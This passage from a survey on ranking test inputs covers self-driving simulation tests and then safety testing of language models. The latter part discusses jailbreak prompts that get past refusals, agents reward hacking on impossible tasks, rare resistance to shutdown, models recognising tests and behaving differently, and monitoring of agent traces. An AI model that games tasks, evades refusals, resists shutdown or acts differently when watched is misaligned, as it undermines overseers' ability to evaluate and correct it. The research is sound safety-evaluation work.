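Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the two kinds of test agree, so that testers could skip the simulator in those cases. Using more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed 95% of the time for Autumn but agreed slightly more than half the time for Chauffeur.

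### A replication with the opposite result

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated an earlier version of the experiment, which was reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and used 50 scenarios. They had two main objections to the earlier version. First, the simulator's autopilot and the network take different paths through a scenario, so the autopilot's steering angles may be wrong for the images the network receives. Second, an average over the whole run can hide a large error. If a car steers correctly for 57 seconds and is then off by 20° for three seconds, its average error is only 1°.

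Their replication used the networks Autumn and Chauffeur to steer a small radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track, both physically and in simulation. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images with effects such as noise, blur and fog. For each network in each setting, they compared 18 runs in which the car left the track with 18 in which it didn't. They measured the steering error only over the three seconds before the car left the track. For the correct angle, they took the label of the most similar training image from the same part of the track.

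| Setting | Part of a failing run measured | Failures missed, of 18 (Autumn / Chauffeur) | False alarms, of 18 (Autumn / Chauffeur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whole run | 11 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| Simulator | Last three seconds | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Physical car | Last three seconds | 2 / 0 or 2 | 4 / 5 |

(The paper's text and its table disagree about how many failures Chauffeur missed on the physical car.)

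In the simulator, offline errors and failures agreed in 94% of runs for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline testing can reveal most failures if testers measure errors on the right images against accurate labels. Some of the false alarms on the physical car came from harmless differences in driving style between the human and the network. In one case, the human driver corrected the car's course after a bend, while the network steered straight ahead and stayed on the track.

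The replication makes a good case that averaging hid many errors in the original study, but its method relies on information that a tester ranking scenarios before running them wouldn't have. Stocco and colleagues could pick the last three seconds only because they already knew when the car had left the track, and the images came from the failed run itself. The corruptions also made the task easier. Images were corrupted in all of the failing runs and none of the safe ones, so a score that only detected fog or blur would have separated the two groups well.

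A tester could avoid the first problem by scoring each stored recording on its worst three seconds instead of its average. That might catch sudden errors, but it would still miss errors that arise only after the car has drifted into a position the recording doesn't show.

### Newer driving systems

Many recent systems plan a path instead of only choosing a steering angle, and offline benchmarks now score safety and progress as well as similarity to a human driver. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight such systems on an offline benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. The overall offline score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance. The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems. The part that measures progress along the route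 had a correlation of 0.83. Very cautious systems ranked high offline but lost points in the closed loop for driving slowly or running out of time.

If offline scores correlate with closed-loop driving across systems, they can help a company decide which system to develop further. But to find dangerous behaviour, the company needs to know in which scenarios a particular system will crash, and an overall correlation doesn't show that. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 checkpoints for each of two versions of one driving model, and better offline collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. The suggested reason is that other road users in the recordings don't react to the car, whereas real ones would. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that offline tests can't measure whether a car recovers from a mistake. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends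 using at least one offline test and one closed-loop test.

Stored inputs are more reliable for repeating a failure that testers have already found. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages that reached a car's planning software during full simulations and later fed them to that software alone. This reproduced the same 658 collisions and took 44–78% less time.

### Labelling road images at Hyundai

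Carmakers also have to label images to train and check the part of the system that recognises the road, and offline rankings can save money on this labelling. One example is the Hyundai study by Kim and colleagues, which introduced the Mahalanobis version of surprise adequacy (a measure of distance from the training data). Hyundai's network assigns every pixel to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface, so annotators must colour in each region by hand. Kim and colleagues estimated that labelling one second of video would cost roughly $300–600 at public prices, with three annotators per image.

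The network's accuracy for each class was measured by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy tended to be lower on more surprising test images, with a rank correlation between surprise and accuracy of −0.72 for the road surface, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. The most surprising images often showed complicated shadows, several vehicles or bright headlights at night, while the least surprising mostly showed empty road.

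Kim and colleagues then simulated a company that labels only the more surprising images and accepts the network's answer on the rest. When the company skipped labelling up to half of the images, the network scored below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings on fewer than 5% of the skipped ones. The test set had 972 images with vehicles, so skipping half of those would miss at most about 24 serious errors.

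This is a large saving for routine evaluation, but nobody checked whether the 24 images included a dangerous failure. The accuracy score can hide one because it combines all the vehicles in an image. If a network finds a lorry covering 19,000 pixels but misses a motorcycle covering 1,000, it still scores 0.95 for vehicles. Hyundai's classes didn't include pedestrians. The study also didn't measure driving, so it can't show whether the errors it found, or those it skipped, would have led to a collision.

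### Ordering simulated drives

Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2021), in *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments*, ranked closed-loop tests. Each test is a simulated road, and the car fails if it strays more than two metres from the centre of its lane. Their tool, SDC-Prioritizer, tries to run varied roads early while keeping the running time low, on the assumption that varied tests reveal failures sooner. It doesn't try to predict which roads will cause a failure.

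The tool describes each road by 16 features that are available before the test, such as its length, the number of turns and how sharp they are. It estimates the running time from earlier runs. The simpler of its two versions looks for the order that maximises

sum over positions i ≥ 2 of: distance(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) / (cost(tᵢ) × i)

Here tᵢ is the test in position i, and the distance measures how much its road differs from the previous test's road. A test adds more to the sum if this distance is large, the test is quick to run and it comes early in the order. The better version treats variety and running time as separate goals. It uses a genetic algorithm to find many good compromises between them, then picks a balanced one.

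Birchler and colleagues tried SDC-Prioritizer on three sets of 1,178 to 5,638 tests. They scored each order with a version of APFD, a measure of how early failures are found, that accounts for running time. A random order averaged 49.9, a greedy method that also used variety and running time averaged 79.5, and the better version of SDC-Prioritizer averaged about three points more than that. On one set with 1,045 failing tests, it found 845 of the failures in the first fifth of the running time, compared with 225 for a random order. Computing the order took less than 13 minutes, while running a full set took between 16 and 106 hours.

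Part of this gain probably comes from running short tests first, since finding more failures per hour raises the score. Birchler and colleagues didn't test an order based on running time alone, which would have shown how much variety contributes. They found that the orders with the most variety and the longest running times early on scored worst.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare or severe failures. Between 19% and 45% of the tests failed, and Birchler and colleagues gave every failure the same severity because they knew of no way to measure it for self-driving cars. The simulated drivers already knew the shape of the road, so the experiment didn't test a neural network's vision, and most failures came from driving too aggressively for the bends.

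### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied failures that are thousands of times rarer. In their example, a company considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident from random testing that its car crashes less often than once in that distance, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles.

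The experiments used agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One type drove a simulated racing car, and any collision with a wall was a catastrophic failure. The other had to keep a simulated human body standing, and falling over was the failure. The starting condition for each attempt, or episode, was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the body.

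The obvious approach is to collect failures of the finished agent and train a predictor on them. That doesn't work when failures are this rare. A typical finished humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, and its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. Repeating that many episodes would produce only two or three failures to learn from, and there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none. Uesato and colleagues instead used the failures that the agent had while it was still learning. Their method has four steps:

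1. During training, record the starting condition of each episode, how far training has progressed and whether the agent failed. For agents that add random noise to their actions while learning, record the amount of noise too. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent fails nearly all the time.
2. Train a separate neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition and a stage of training.
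3. To test the finished agent, draw a large number of starting conditions at random (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and repeat until it fails.

Step 3 is a form of test input prioritization. It ranks an unlabelled pool of starting conditions by predicted probability, with a budget of one test per pool. The predictor runs quickly, so running the episodes takes nearly all the time. Unlike an uncertainty score, the predictor is trained on the event that the tester wants to prevent.

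The next table shows how many episodes it took on average to find one failure. Each cell gives the median for five agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The saving in time was smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For driving, finding a failure took 2.7 hours with random testing and about six minutes with the predictor, including five minutes to train it. For the humanoid, it took 77 hours with random testing and about an hour and a quarter with the predictor.

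Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred. An agent can learn to handle the cases it has met while still failing on similar ones. Rerunning old failures misses those similar cases, which a predictor can identify.

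### Do weaker agents fail in the same ways?

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, though not necessarily at the same rates. For example, a half-trained driver might crash on 20% of tracks with a hairpin bend and 2% of other tracks, while the finished driver crashes on 0.2% and 0.02%. A predictor that learned only the half-trained driver's rates would overestimate the finished driver's by a factor of 100, but it would still direct the tester to the hairpins, where a crash is ten times as likely.

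The ranking stays correct if the probability of failure equals the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent. A weak agent that fails 1,000 times as often then provides 1,000 times as many examples of what makes a starting condition difficult. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real agents don't follow this formula exactly.

The assumption doesn't hold if training creates a new kind of failure. For example, a fully trained driver might go so fast that it loses control on gentle bends, where earlier, slower versions never crashed. The predictor would give those tracks a low probability of failure, so the tester would rarely try them. This is a realistic concern, because when Uesato and colleagues measured 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training, the later ones weren't always more reliable.

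There is some evidence that the predictor didn't overlook much in these two tasks. Uesato and colleagues also used it to estimate the overall failure rate, with weights to correct for choosing difficult cases. The estimates were fairly stable, whereas they would have been very unstable if the predictor had given most failures too low a probability. But the researchers counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a factor of three, so they could have missed a kind of failure that made up 1% of the total.

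Testers can limit the delay caused by a poor predictor by running random tests alongside the ones it selects. If they chose half of the episodes at random, the search would take at most about twice as long as purely random testing, even if the predictor were useless. For the humanoid, the predictor also gave higher probabilities of failure to poses unlike any in its training records, so the search was less likely to skip unfamiliar cases.

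The tasks were simple. Twelve numbers described each track, there was no other traffic, and a scrape along the wall counted as much as a head-on crash. The search also stopped at the first failure, so the results don't show how many different faults it would have found. Still, the failures were similar in rarity to those that matter in practice, and rarer than those of any image classifier in the earlier comparisons.

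### Ranking scenarios by hazard

More recent work tries to measure hazard from the movements of vehicles and people. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025) look for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. Their tool, Foresee, forecasts where the car and nearby road users are heading and ranks moments in the drive by the risk of a collision. It then cuts out a short scene around each of the riskiest moments, changes the nearest road user slightly and runs the scene again. For instance, if a slow van narrowly missed the car at a junction, Foresee might replace it with a faster one.

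In 34,416 simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and 38% more than SelfOracle, an existing failure predictor. It was also 2.5 times as fast as random choice and 1.4 times as fast as SelfOracle. Foresee's ranking doesn't depend on the network's confidence, so it can pick out a scene where the system is confidently wrong, as long as the mistake brings the car close to something. It would miss a confident mistake such as driving through a stop sign on an empty road, because there is no near miss.

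Foresee can also create collisions that aren't the car's fault. One of its changes gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle, which might send that vehicle into the car's path too late for any driver to react. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) offers a way to deal with this, which is to rank tests by how few safe ways of driving remain. The most useful tests are the hardest ones that a good driver could still pass, such as those where only one of many possible reactions avoids a crash. If no reaction avoids it, the crash reveals nothing about the system.

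Another approach learns to predict from a test's features whether it is hazardous. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) ranks simulated tests by the features that best predict safety-critical failures. It remains important to compare all such methods with random testing. *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems* (2024) repeated a study in which a learned method for generating driving tests had beaten random generation, and found no such advantage.

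### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, defines success better than a count of failures does. It covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken down, for example because the software can't cope with an unusual situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they have good reason to think the remaining risk is acceptably low.

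By this standard, a ranking succeeds if it finds unknown hazardous scenarios sooner than random testing would. Fifty crashes on the same kind of hairpin count as one discovery. A misread sign counts only if the mistake could lead to harm, so the scenario has to include the car's speed and the traffic at the junction as well as the image.

The scenario also has to be in the pool, or be one the simulator can produce. Ul Haq and colleagues built their scenarios from 32 attributes, and Uesato and colleagues varied only the track or the pose.

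A direct test would hide a few examples of one hazardous scenario among many thousands of ordinary drives, without telling the people who build the ranking what to look for. Researchers could then measure how many simulations each method needs to find the first hazardous example. Uesato and colleagues came closest, since nobody chose the failures in advance, but their agents faced only one kind of catastrophe at a time.

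## Ranking prompts in safety tests of language models

A simulator can detect a collision automatically, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement. In most safety tests of chatbots, the inputs are prompts (the texts that users send), many of which ask for help with something harmful. The chatbot passes if it refuses or gives a harmless answer. A tester with thousands of prompts wants to know which ones can produce a harmful answer.

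### A judge instead of a label

A language model can refuse a request acceptably, or comply with it harmfully, in countless ways, so testers cannot compare its answer with a single correct one written in advance, as they can with the label of a road sign. Instead, they usually give each answer to a second language model, called the judge, which serves as the oracle and has instructions on what counts as harmful. The judge can assess hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than people could read, but it makes mistakes.

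The same prompt can also produce different answers. The road-sign network always puts the same image in the same class, whereas a chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so it might refuse a request 99 times and comply the hundredth time. Each prompt therefore has a failure probability p, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this chance is 5% with five answers and 78% with 150.

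When a judge model gives the verdicts, a ranking also has to save computation instead of human labelling. Generating and judging many answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so the tester has to limit the total number of answers and decide which prompts should get more of them.

### Why class-probability scores don't carry over

Uncertainty scores worked for the language models that classify program code because those models choose from fixed labels. A chatbot gives probabilities for the next word or part of a word, not for "safe" and "harmful". Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to begin its answer to one prompt with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "I can't", and always goes on to refuse. The entropy of its first word is high, although every answer is safe. On another prompt, it almost always begins with the same word and goes on to give a harmful answer, so the entropy is low.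 A ranking by entropy would put the prompt with safe answers first.

A prompt's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers to it. There are far too many possible answers to list, so a tester has to estimate the probability by generating a sample of answers and judging them.

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty about the outcome would favour the wrong prompts. It would be highest for prompts that fail about half the time, and sampling five answers to each would expose 97% of those anyway. A prompt that fails once in 200 answers would rank low, because the model is almost certain to refuse.

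### Failures that five answers miss

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts produce such rare failures. They used all 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, which groups prompts by the kinds of risk named in regulations and company policies. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered every prompt five times. In a separate run, each model answered every prompt 150 times, giving more than 850,000 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

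A hidden failure here is a prompt with no unsafe answer in the short run but at least one in the long run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, short run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, long run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, short run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer, long run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no unsafe answer in the short run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
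| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, because five answers to each of 5,694 prompts are already a large sample. But the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A company that stopped after five answers would know the overall rate accurately but miss half of the prompts that can fail. Those prompts matter in a popular chatbot, because a prompt with a 1% chance of failing would produce about 10,000 unsafe answers if people sent it a million times. Keita Broadwater's earlier paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), used the same kind of repeated sampling to look for models that seem robust on a broad benchmark but fail when people use them repeatedly.

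### Predicting which prompts will fail

The ranking uses only the prompts and the results of the short run:

1. Convert each prompt into 1,024 numbers with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Add 35 simple measures of the text, such as its length, its readability and whether it contains certain keywords.
2. Train a predictor on these numbers and on whether each of the five answers was unsafe. The predictor is XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees.
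3. Score each prompt with a predictor that saw no prompt with the same intent during training, so that it can't simply recognise a near-copy.
4. Leave out the prompts that have already failed, and rank the rest by score.

Broadwater and Broadwater then used the long run to count the hidden failures in the top tenth of each ranking (493 prompts for Qwen and 561 for Gemma).

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
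|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler predictor | 129 | 33 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | 183 | 39 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts | 190 | 36 |
| XGBoost | 201 | 40 |
| XGBoost with benchmark categories and links between prompts | 198 | 44 |

The top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. The two nearest-neighbour rules, which need no trained predictor, did almost as well. They work because prompts similar in meaning to ones that have failed are more likely to fail. Other patterns didn't carry over between the models. The 35 text measures alone found 196 of Qwen's hidden failures but only 24 of Gemma's, barely more than chance.

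The ranking helped less with the model that failed less often, possibly because the predictor had only 84 failing prompts to learn from. The ranking also left 589 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures outside the top tenth, so a low rank doesn't mean that a prompt is safe. A smaller test on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, produced too few hidden failures to support firm conclusions. Without a safety instruction, for instance, Qwen had only 21 hidden failures, 3 of which were in the top tenth. Nobody has tested the ranking on prompts from real users.

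The comparison with random choice also leaves out the option of spreading the answers evenly across prompts. Sampling 150 answers to each of Qwen's top 493 prompts takes 73,950 answers, enough for 15 more answers to each of the 4,923 prompts that had not yet failed. If all the hidden failures had a failure probability of 1%, this even spread would find about 140 of the 790, fewer than the ranking's 201. At 3%, it would find about 290. The two methods would find the same number at about 1.8%, so the ranking is most useful for failures rarer than that.

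### Judge errors over 150 answers

A prompt counts as a hidden failure if the judge marks even one of its 150 answers unsafe, so even rare judge errors can raise the number of hidden failures. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, a prompt that produced only safe answers would have a 14% chance of counting as a hidden failure, which is close to the 16.0% that the experiment found for Qwen.

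To check the judge, one of the researchers scored 200 answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched the researcher's on 80% of them. The judge flagged 73 of the 96 answers that the researcher considered unsafe. It also flagged 17 of the 104 that the researcher accepted, a false-alarm rate of 16%.

That rate can't apply to the whole experiment, because the judge flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's answers and 0.63% of Gemma's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula for correcting a measured rate:

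true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it accepts. Correcting Qwen's 7.5% for the judge's errors, using the figures from the 200 checked answers (sensitivity 0.76, specificity 0.84), gives −15%, which is impossible. About half of the checked answers were unsafe, so they were not typical of the pool and probably included many more borderline cases.

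The two separate runs give a better indication of how many hidden failures could be judge errors. For 4,140 prompts, the judge flagged none of Qwen's 150 answers in the long run. In the short run, it flagged at least one answer to seven of these prompts, or about seven of 20,700 answers (0.034%). Some of the seven may be real failures, so this is a rough upper limit on the rate of judge errors that could affect any safe prompt. At that rate, about 5% of safe prompts would get at least one false alarm in 150 answers, which would account for roughly 220 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures. The estimate is based on only seven prompts, and the true figure could be twice as high, but evenly spread errors are unlikely to explain all 790.

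For Gemma, the same calculation gives about 245 false alarms, more than the 214 hidden failures in the experiment, so based on the totals alone, every hidden failure could be a false alarm. The ranking is evidence against this. If false alarms fell evenly on all prompts, nobody could predict them, but the top tenth of the ranking contained 40 hidden failures, compared with the 21 expected by chance.

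Errors that depend on the subject of the prompt are harder to rule out. All 17 false alarms in the human check had the same label, which the judge gives when it classifies an answer as not a proper refusal. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take speech as input, reports a similar problem. People disagreed with the judge on 46 of 500 answers, and 43 of these were false alarms in which the model had clearly refused and then added harmless remarks on the subject, such as why the request was dangerous.

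If some subjects often lead to answers like these, a predictor trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to rank prompts on those subjects highly. The ranking would then be good at finding judge errors, so its success can't show that the failures are real. It would take only 790 false alarms to produce the result, or 1.2% of the roughly 64,400 Qwen answers that the judge flagged during the long run. In the human check, 19% of the flagged answers were false alarms.

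*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged answers instead of stopping at the first. With one false alarm per 1,000 safe answers, requiring two flagged answers in 150 would cut a safe prompt's chance of counting as a failure from 14% to 1%. But it would also cut the chance of catching a prompt that truly fails once in 200 answers from 53% to 17%. For the rarest failures, having people read the flagged answers would be better. Reading the flagged answers for the 201 hidden failures in Qwen's top tenth would be a small job compared with generating 73,950 answers.

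Like most scores for classifiers, the ranking also ignores harm, so mildly bad advice counts the same as instructions for a serious crime.

### Coverage of harmful subjects

Neuron coverage has a successor designed for safety tests. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, measure how much of a model's internal representation of harmful subjects a set of prompts covers. Their method has four steps:

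1. Run 100 known harmful prompts through the model and record the activations in its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. One direction might reflect how much a prompt concerns violence, and another how much it concerns deception.
3. Measure how far a new prompt's activations lie along each direction.
4. Calculate the coverage of a set of prompts. The simplest of six measures is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. Others count pairs of directions that one prompt activates together, or groups of similar activations that the set reaches.

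The score in step 3 is vᵀ(h − μ), where h is a prompt's activation vector, μ is the average activation vector for the 100 harmful prompts, and v is a direction.

Wei and colleagues divided prompts into batches and ranked the batches by how much each would add to the coverage of a fixed starting set. They tried this on two kinds of pool. In the first, half of the prompts were distinct harmful requests and the rest were paraphrases or harmless instructions, so a good ranking would put the distinct harmful requests first. The second pool contained jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past a model's refusals. Because 70% of these had failed, a good ranking would put the successful ones ahead of them.

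The table shows the area under a curve of good picks found, averaged over three models. A random order should score about 0.5. The RACC column averages the three measures that treat each direction separately.

| Pool | Good picks | RACC | Neuron-level criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | Distinct harmful requests | 0.667 | 0.340 |
| ORBench | Distinct harmful requests | 0.601 | 0.403 |
| SorryBench jailbreak prompts | Successful attacks | 0.698 | 0.561 |

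The widest gap, 0.667 against 0.340, shows that RACC is better at filtering out paraphrases and harmless prompts. This gap doesn't measure failures, since the model may refuse all the distinct requests. Only the last row measures how early the ranking finds failures, and RACC's lead there is smaller. Halfway through the ranking, RACC had found 114 successful attacks and the neuron-level criteria had found 89. On Llama 2, the three measures based on combinations of directions scored 0.590, only slightly better than the neuron-level criteria at 0.568.

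### An earlier result that seems to disagree

Neuron coverage looked more promising in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much coverage each new prompt added to that of 1,500 ordinary queries. A simple threshold on the added coverage distinguished jailbreak prompts from paraphrases of ordinary queries with 84–91% accuracy, depending on the model. The paper proposed testing the prompts above the threshold first.

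Neuron coverage rises more when a new prompt is unlike those in the starting set, so the choice of starting set explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues started with ordinary queries, which made jailbreak prompts unusual, whereas Wei and colleagues started with harmful requests, which made harmless instructions unusual. When Wei and colleagues added harmless instructions to the SorryBench requests, coverage rose by an average of 21.6% under the neuron-level criteria and by 0.8% under RACC.

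The 2024 result also concerns the type of prompt, not the model's answer. In the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, adding 500 jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage by an average of 15.2%. Adding 500 plain harmful requests, the kind that models usually refuse, raised it by 6.2%, and 500 paraphrases by 3.2%.

### Harms outside the calibration set

RACC avoids the problem with harmless prompts by measuring only directions that matter for known harms, but this makes it depend on the 100 prompts that define those directions. Wei and colleagues tested this by taking the directions from just two categories of harm. Test prompts from two other categories had 25% lower coverage, on average across the six measures, than test prompts from the original two. As they argue, this is evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it is also a weakness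 for a tester looking for a harm that nobody has thought of, because prompts about that harm would tend to add less coverage and rank lower.

A prompt with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous either. On one of the six measures, the prompt that added the most coverage was a harmless question about protecting data from hackers. RACC also requires access to a model's activations, and the experiments used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

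### Choosing varied inputs

Developers who can't see inside a model can still compare the text of its inputs. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) repeatedly pick the input least like those already tested. Their best measure of distance uses file compression. If two texts share many patterns, they take up little more space compressed together than one does compressed alone, so the distance between them is small.

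The method was tested on 46 ordinary tasks with checkable answers, such as logic puzzles and sorting news articles. Its average APFD was about 54, compared with about 50 for a random order. It scored 82.6 against 48.3 for a random order on a task about following directions, but 35.6 against 49.9 on a deduction puzzle. It did worse than a random order on 17 of the 46 tasks.

A variation that avoids only inputs similar to those the model has handled correctly worked slightly better. It lets the search stay close to earlier failures, following the same reasoning as the nearest-neighbour rules for unsafe prompts. However, Yoon and colleagues counted an input as a pass if at least half of the model's repeated answers were correct. That threshold makes sense for ordinary tasks, but in a safety test it would pass a prompt that produces a harmful answer 40% of the time.

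### Writing new questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new questions instead of ranking a fixed pool. The new questions either cover topics that the search hasn't reached or make small changes to earlier questions. The method chooses which question to build on by much the same rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in their search for confident mistakes, balancing questions whose offshoots the tested model often got wrong against questions the search has seldom used. Web searches and short programs help establish the right answers.

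The method found between 10 and 19 clusters of failures in each of four models, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks. The difference doesn't come from finding more failures, since for Llama 3.1 8B, 241 failures from benchmarks formed 4 clusters, while 239 from the new method formed 19. But the method is designed to find new topics, and the clusters depend partly on topic, so several clusters could have the same cause. Huang and colleagues also limited the search to questions with a verifiable answer, which excludes most questions about harm.

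### Scenarios for agents

Agents are language models that act through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. An agent fails dangerously when it takes a harmful action, and testing for this requires a scenario with a task, a user and a working environment. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) notes that a fixed test procedure stops working when an agent takes an unexpected path. Each test may involve dozens of steps, so repeatedly testing a large pool of scenarios takes far more computation than it would with single prompts.

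Researchers usually start from a list of risks when choosing scenarios. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family of risks, and a language model used them as examples to produce 100 candidates for each of 16 narrower categories. Scores from a language model and fixed rules then reduced these to 67 per category, or 1,072 scenarios. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) first lists unsafe ways in which an agent might use its tools, such as acting on outdated information, and then turns each into a test. Both approaches give broad coverage of risks that someone has described, but they don't by themselves predict which scenarios a particular agent will fail.

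In another approach, a model called the auditor invents the scenario and plays the user and the environment, and a judge scores the agent's behaviour. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the results depend on what the auditor has read. They used Petri, a widely used auditing tool, with four pairings of auditor and agent. One behaviour they tested for was reward hacking, defined here as using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible programming task. The judges scored it from 1 to 10.

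Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. Giving it records of the agent's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark had most of the same effect, so the records themselves contributed little. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's pressure.

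A ranking of scenarios could depend as much on the auditor's instructions as on the agent. A low score may mean that the agent is safe in that scenario or that the auditor wrote a weak test. Models also often identify a scenario as a possible test and may behave differently as a result.

Slater and colleagues had planned to study more serious behaviour, including resistance to being shut down, but dropped it because it hardly ever occurred in pilot runs. A ranking would be most valuable for rare behaviour like this, but also hardest to build, because both the predictor that Broadwater and Broadwater used and the nearest-neighbour rules need some failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues solved this problem in simulated driving by learning from the failures of weaker agents. Testers could try the same with earlier versions of a language model, or learn from milder misconduct such as reward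 hacking. Either approach would help only if the scenarios that provoke the earlier or milder failures also make the serious ones more likely.

Testers can also prioritize after an agent has acted. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses low-compute rules to decide when a language model should check the agent's logged actions. This reduces the number of checks but misses somewhat more unsafe behaviour, and it can't reveal a harmful action that no scenario has provoked.

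## What a ranked test set says about the failure rate

Testers who have found failures at the top of a ranking usually also want to know how often the model fails overall. The labels they already have are misleading because of selection bias, since those inputs were chosen for being likely to fail. For the road-sign company, 120 failures among 200 labels would suggest a failure rate of 60%, when the true rate is 5%. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, add that the overestimate is larger for overconfident models, so it can also distort a comparison between two networks. Zhang and colleagues calculated accuracy directly from the selected inputs, so their benchmark doesn't correct for this bias.

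### When the top of the ranking is clean

Suppose the company labels the top 200 images and finds no failures. This would bound the failure rate on the other 9,800 only if the model were no more likely to fail on lower-ranked images than on those at the top. Confident failures break that assumption because they can rank near the bottom, and labels at the top give no information about them.

A random sample does support an upper bound on the failure rate. If a share p of the pool fails, the chance that n random tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

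If the company labels 200 random images and none is a misread stop sign, misread stop signs make up less than about 1.5% of the pool, which could still be 150 images. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 random images, three times as many as it has. It could label all 10,000 and know the exact rate for its pool. But even if it found no misread stop signs, the rate on future images could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and that bound holds only if those images resemble the pool.

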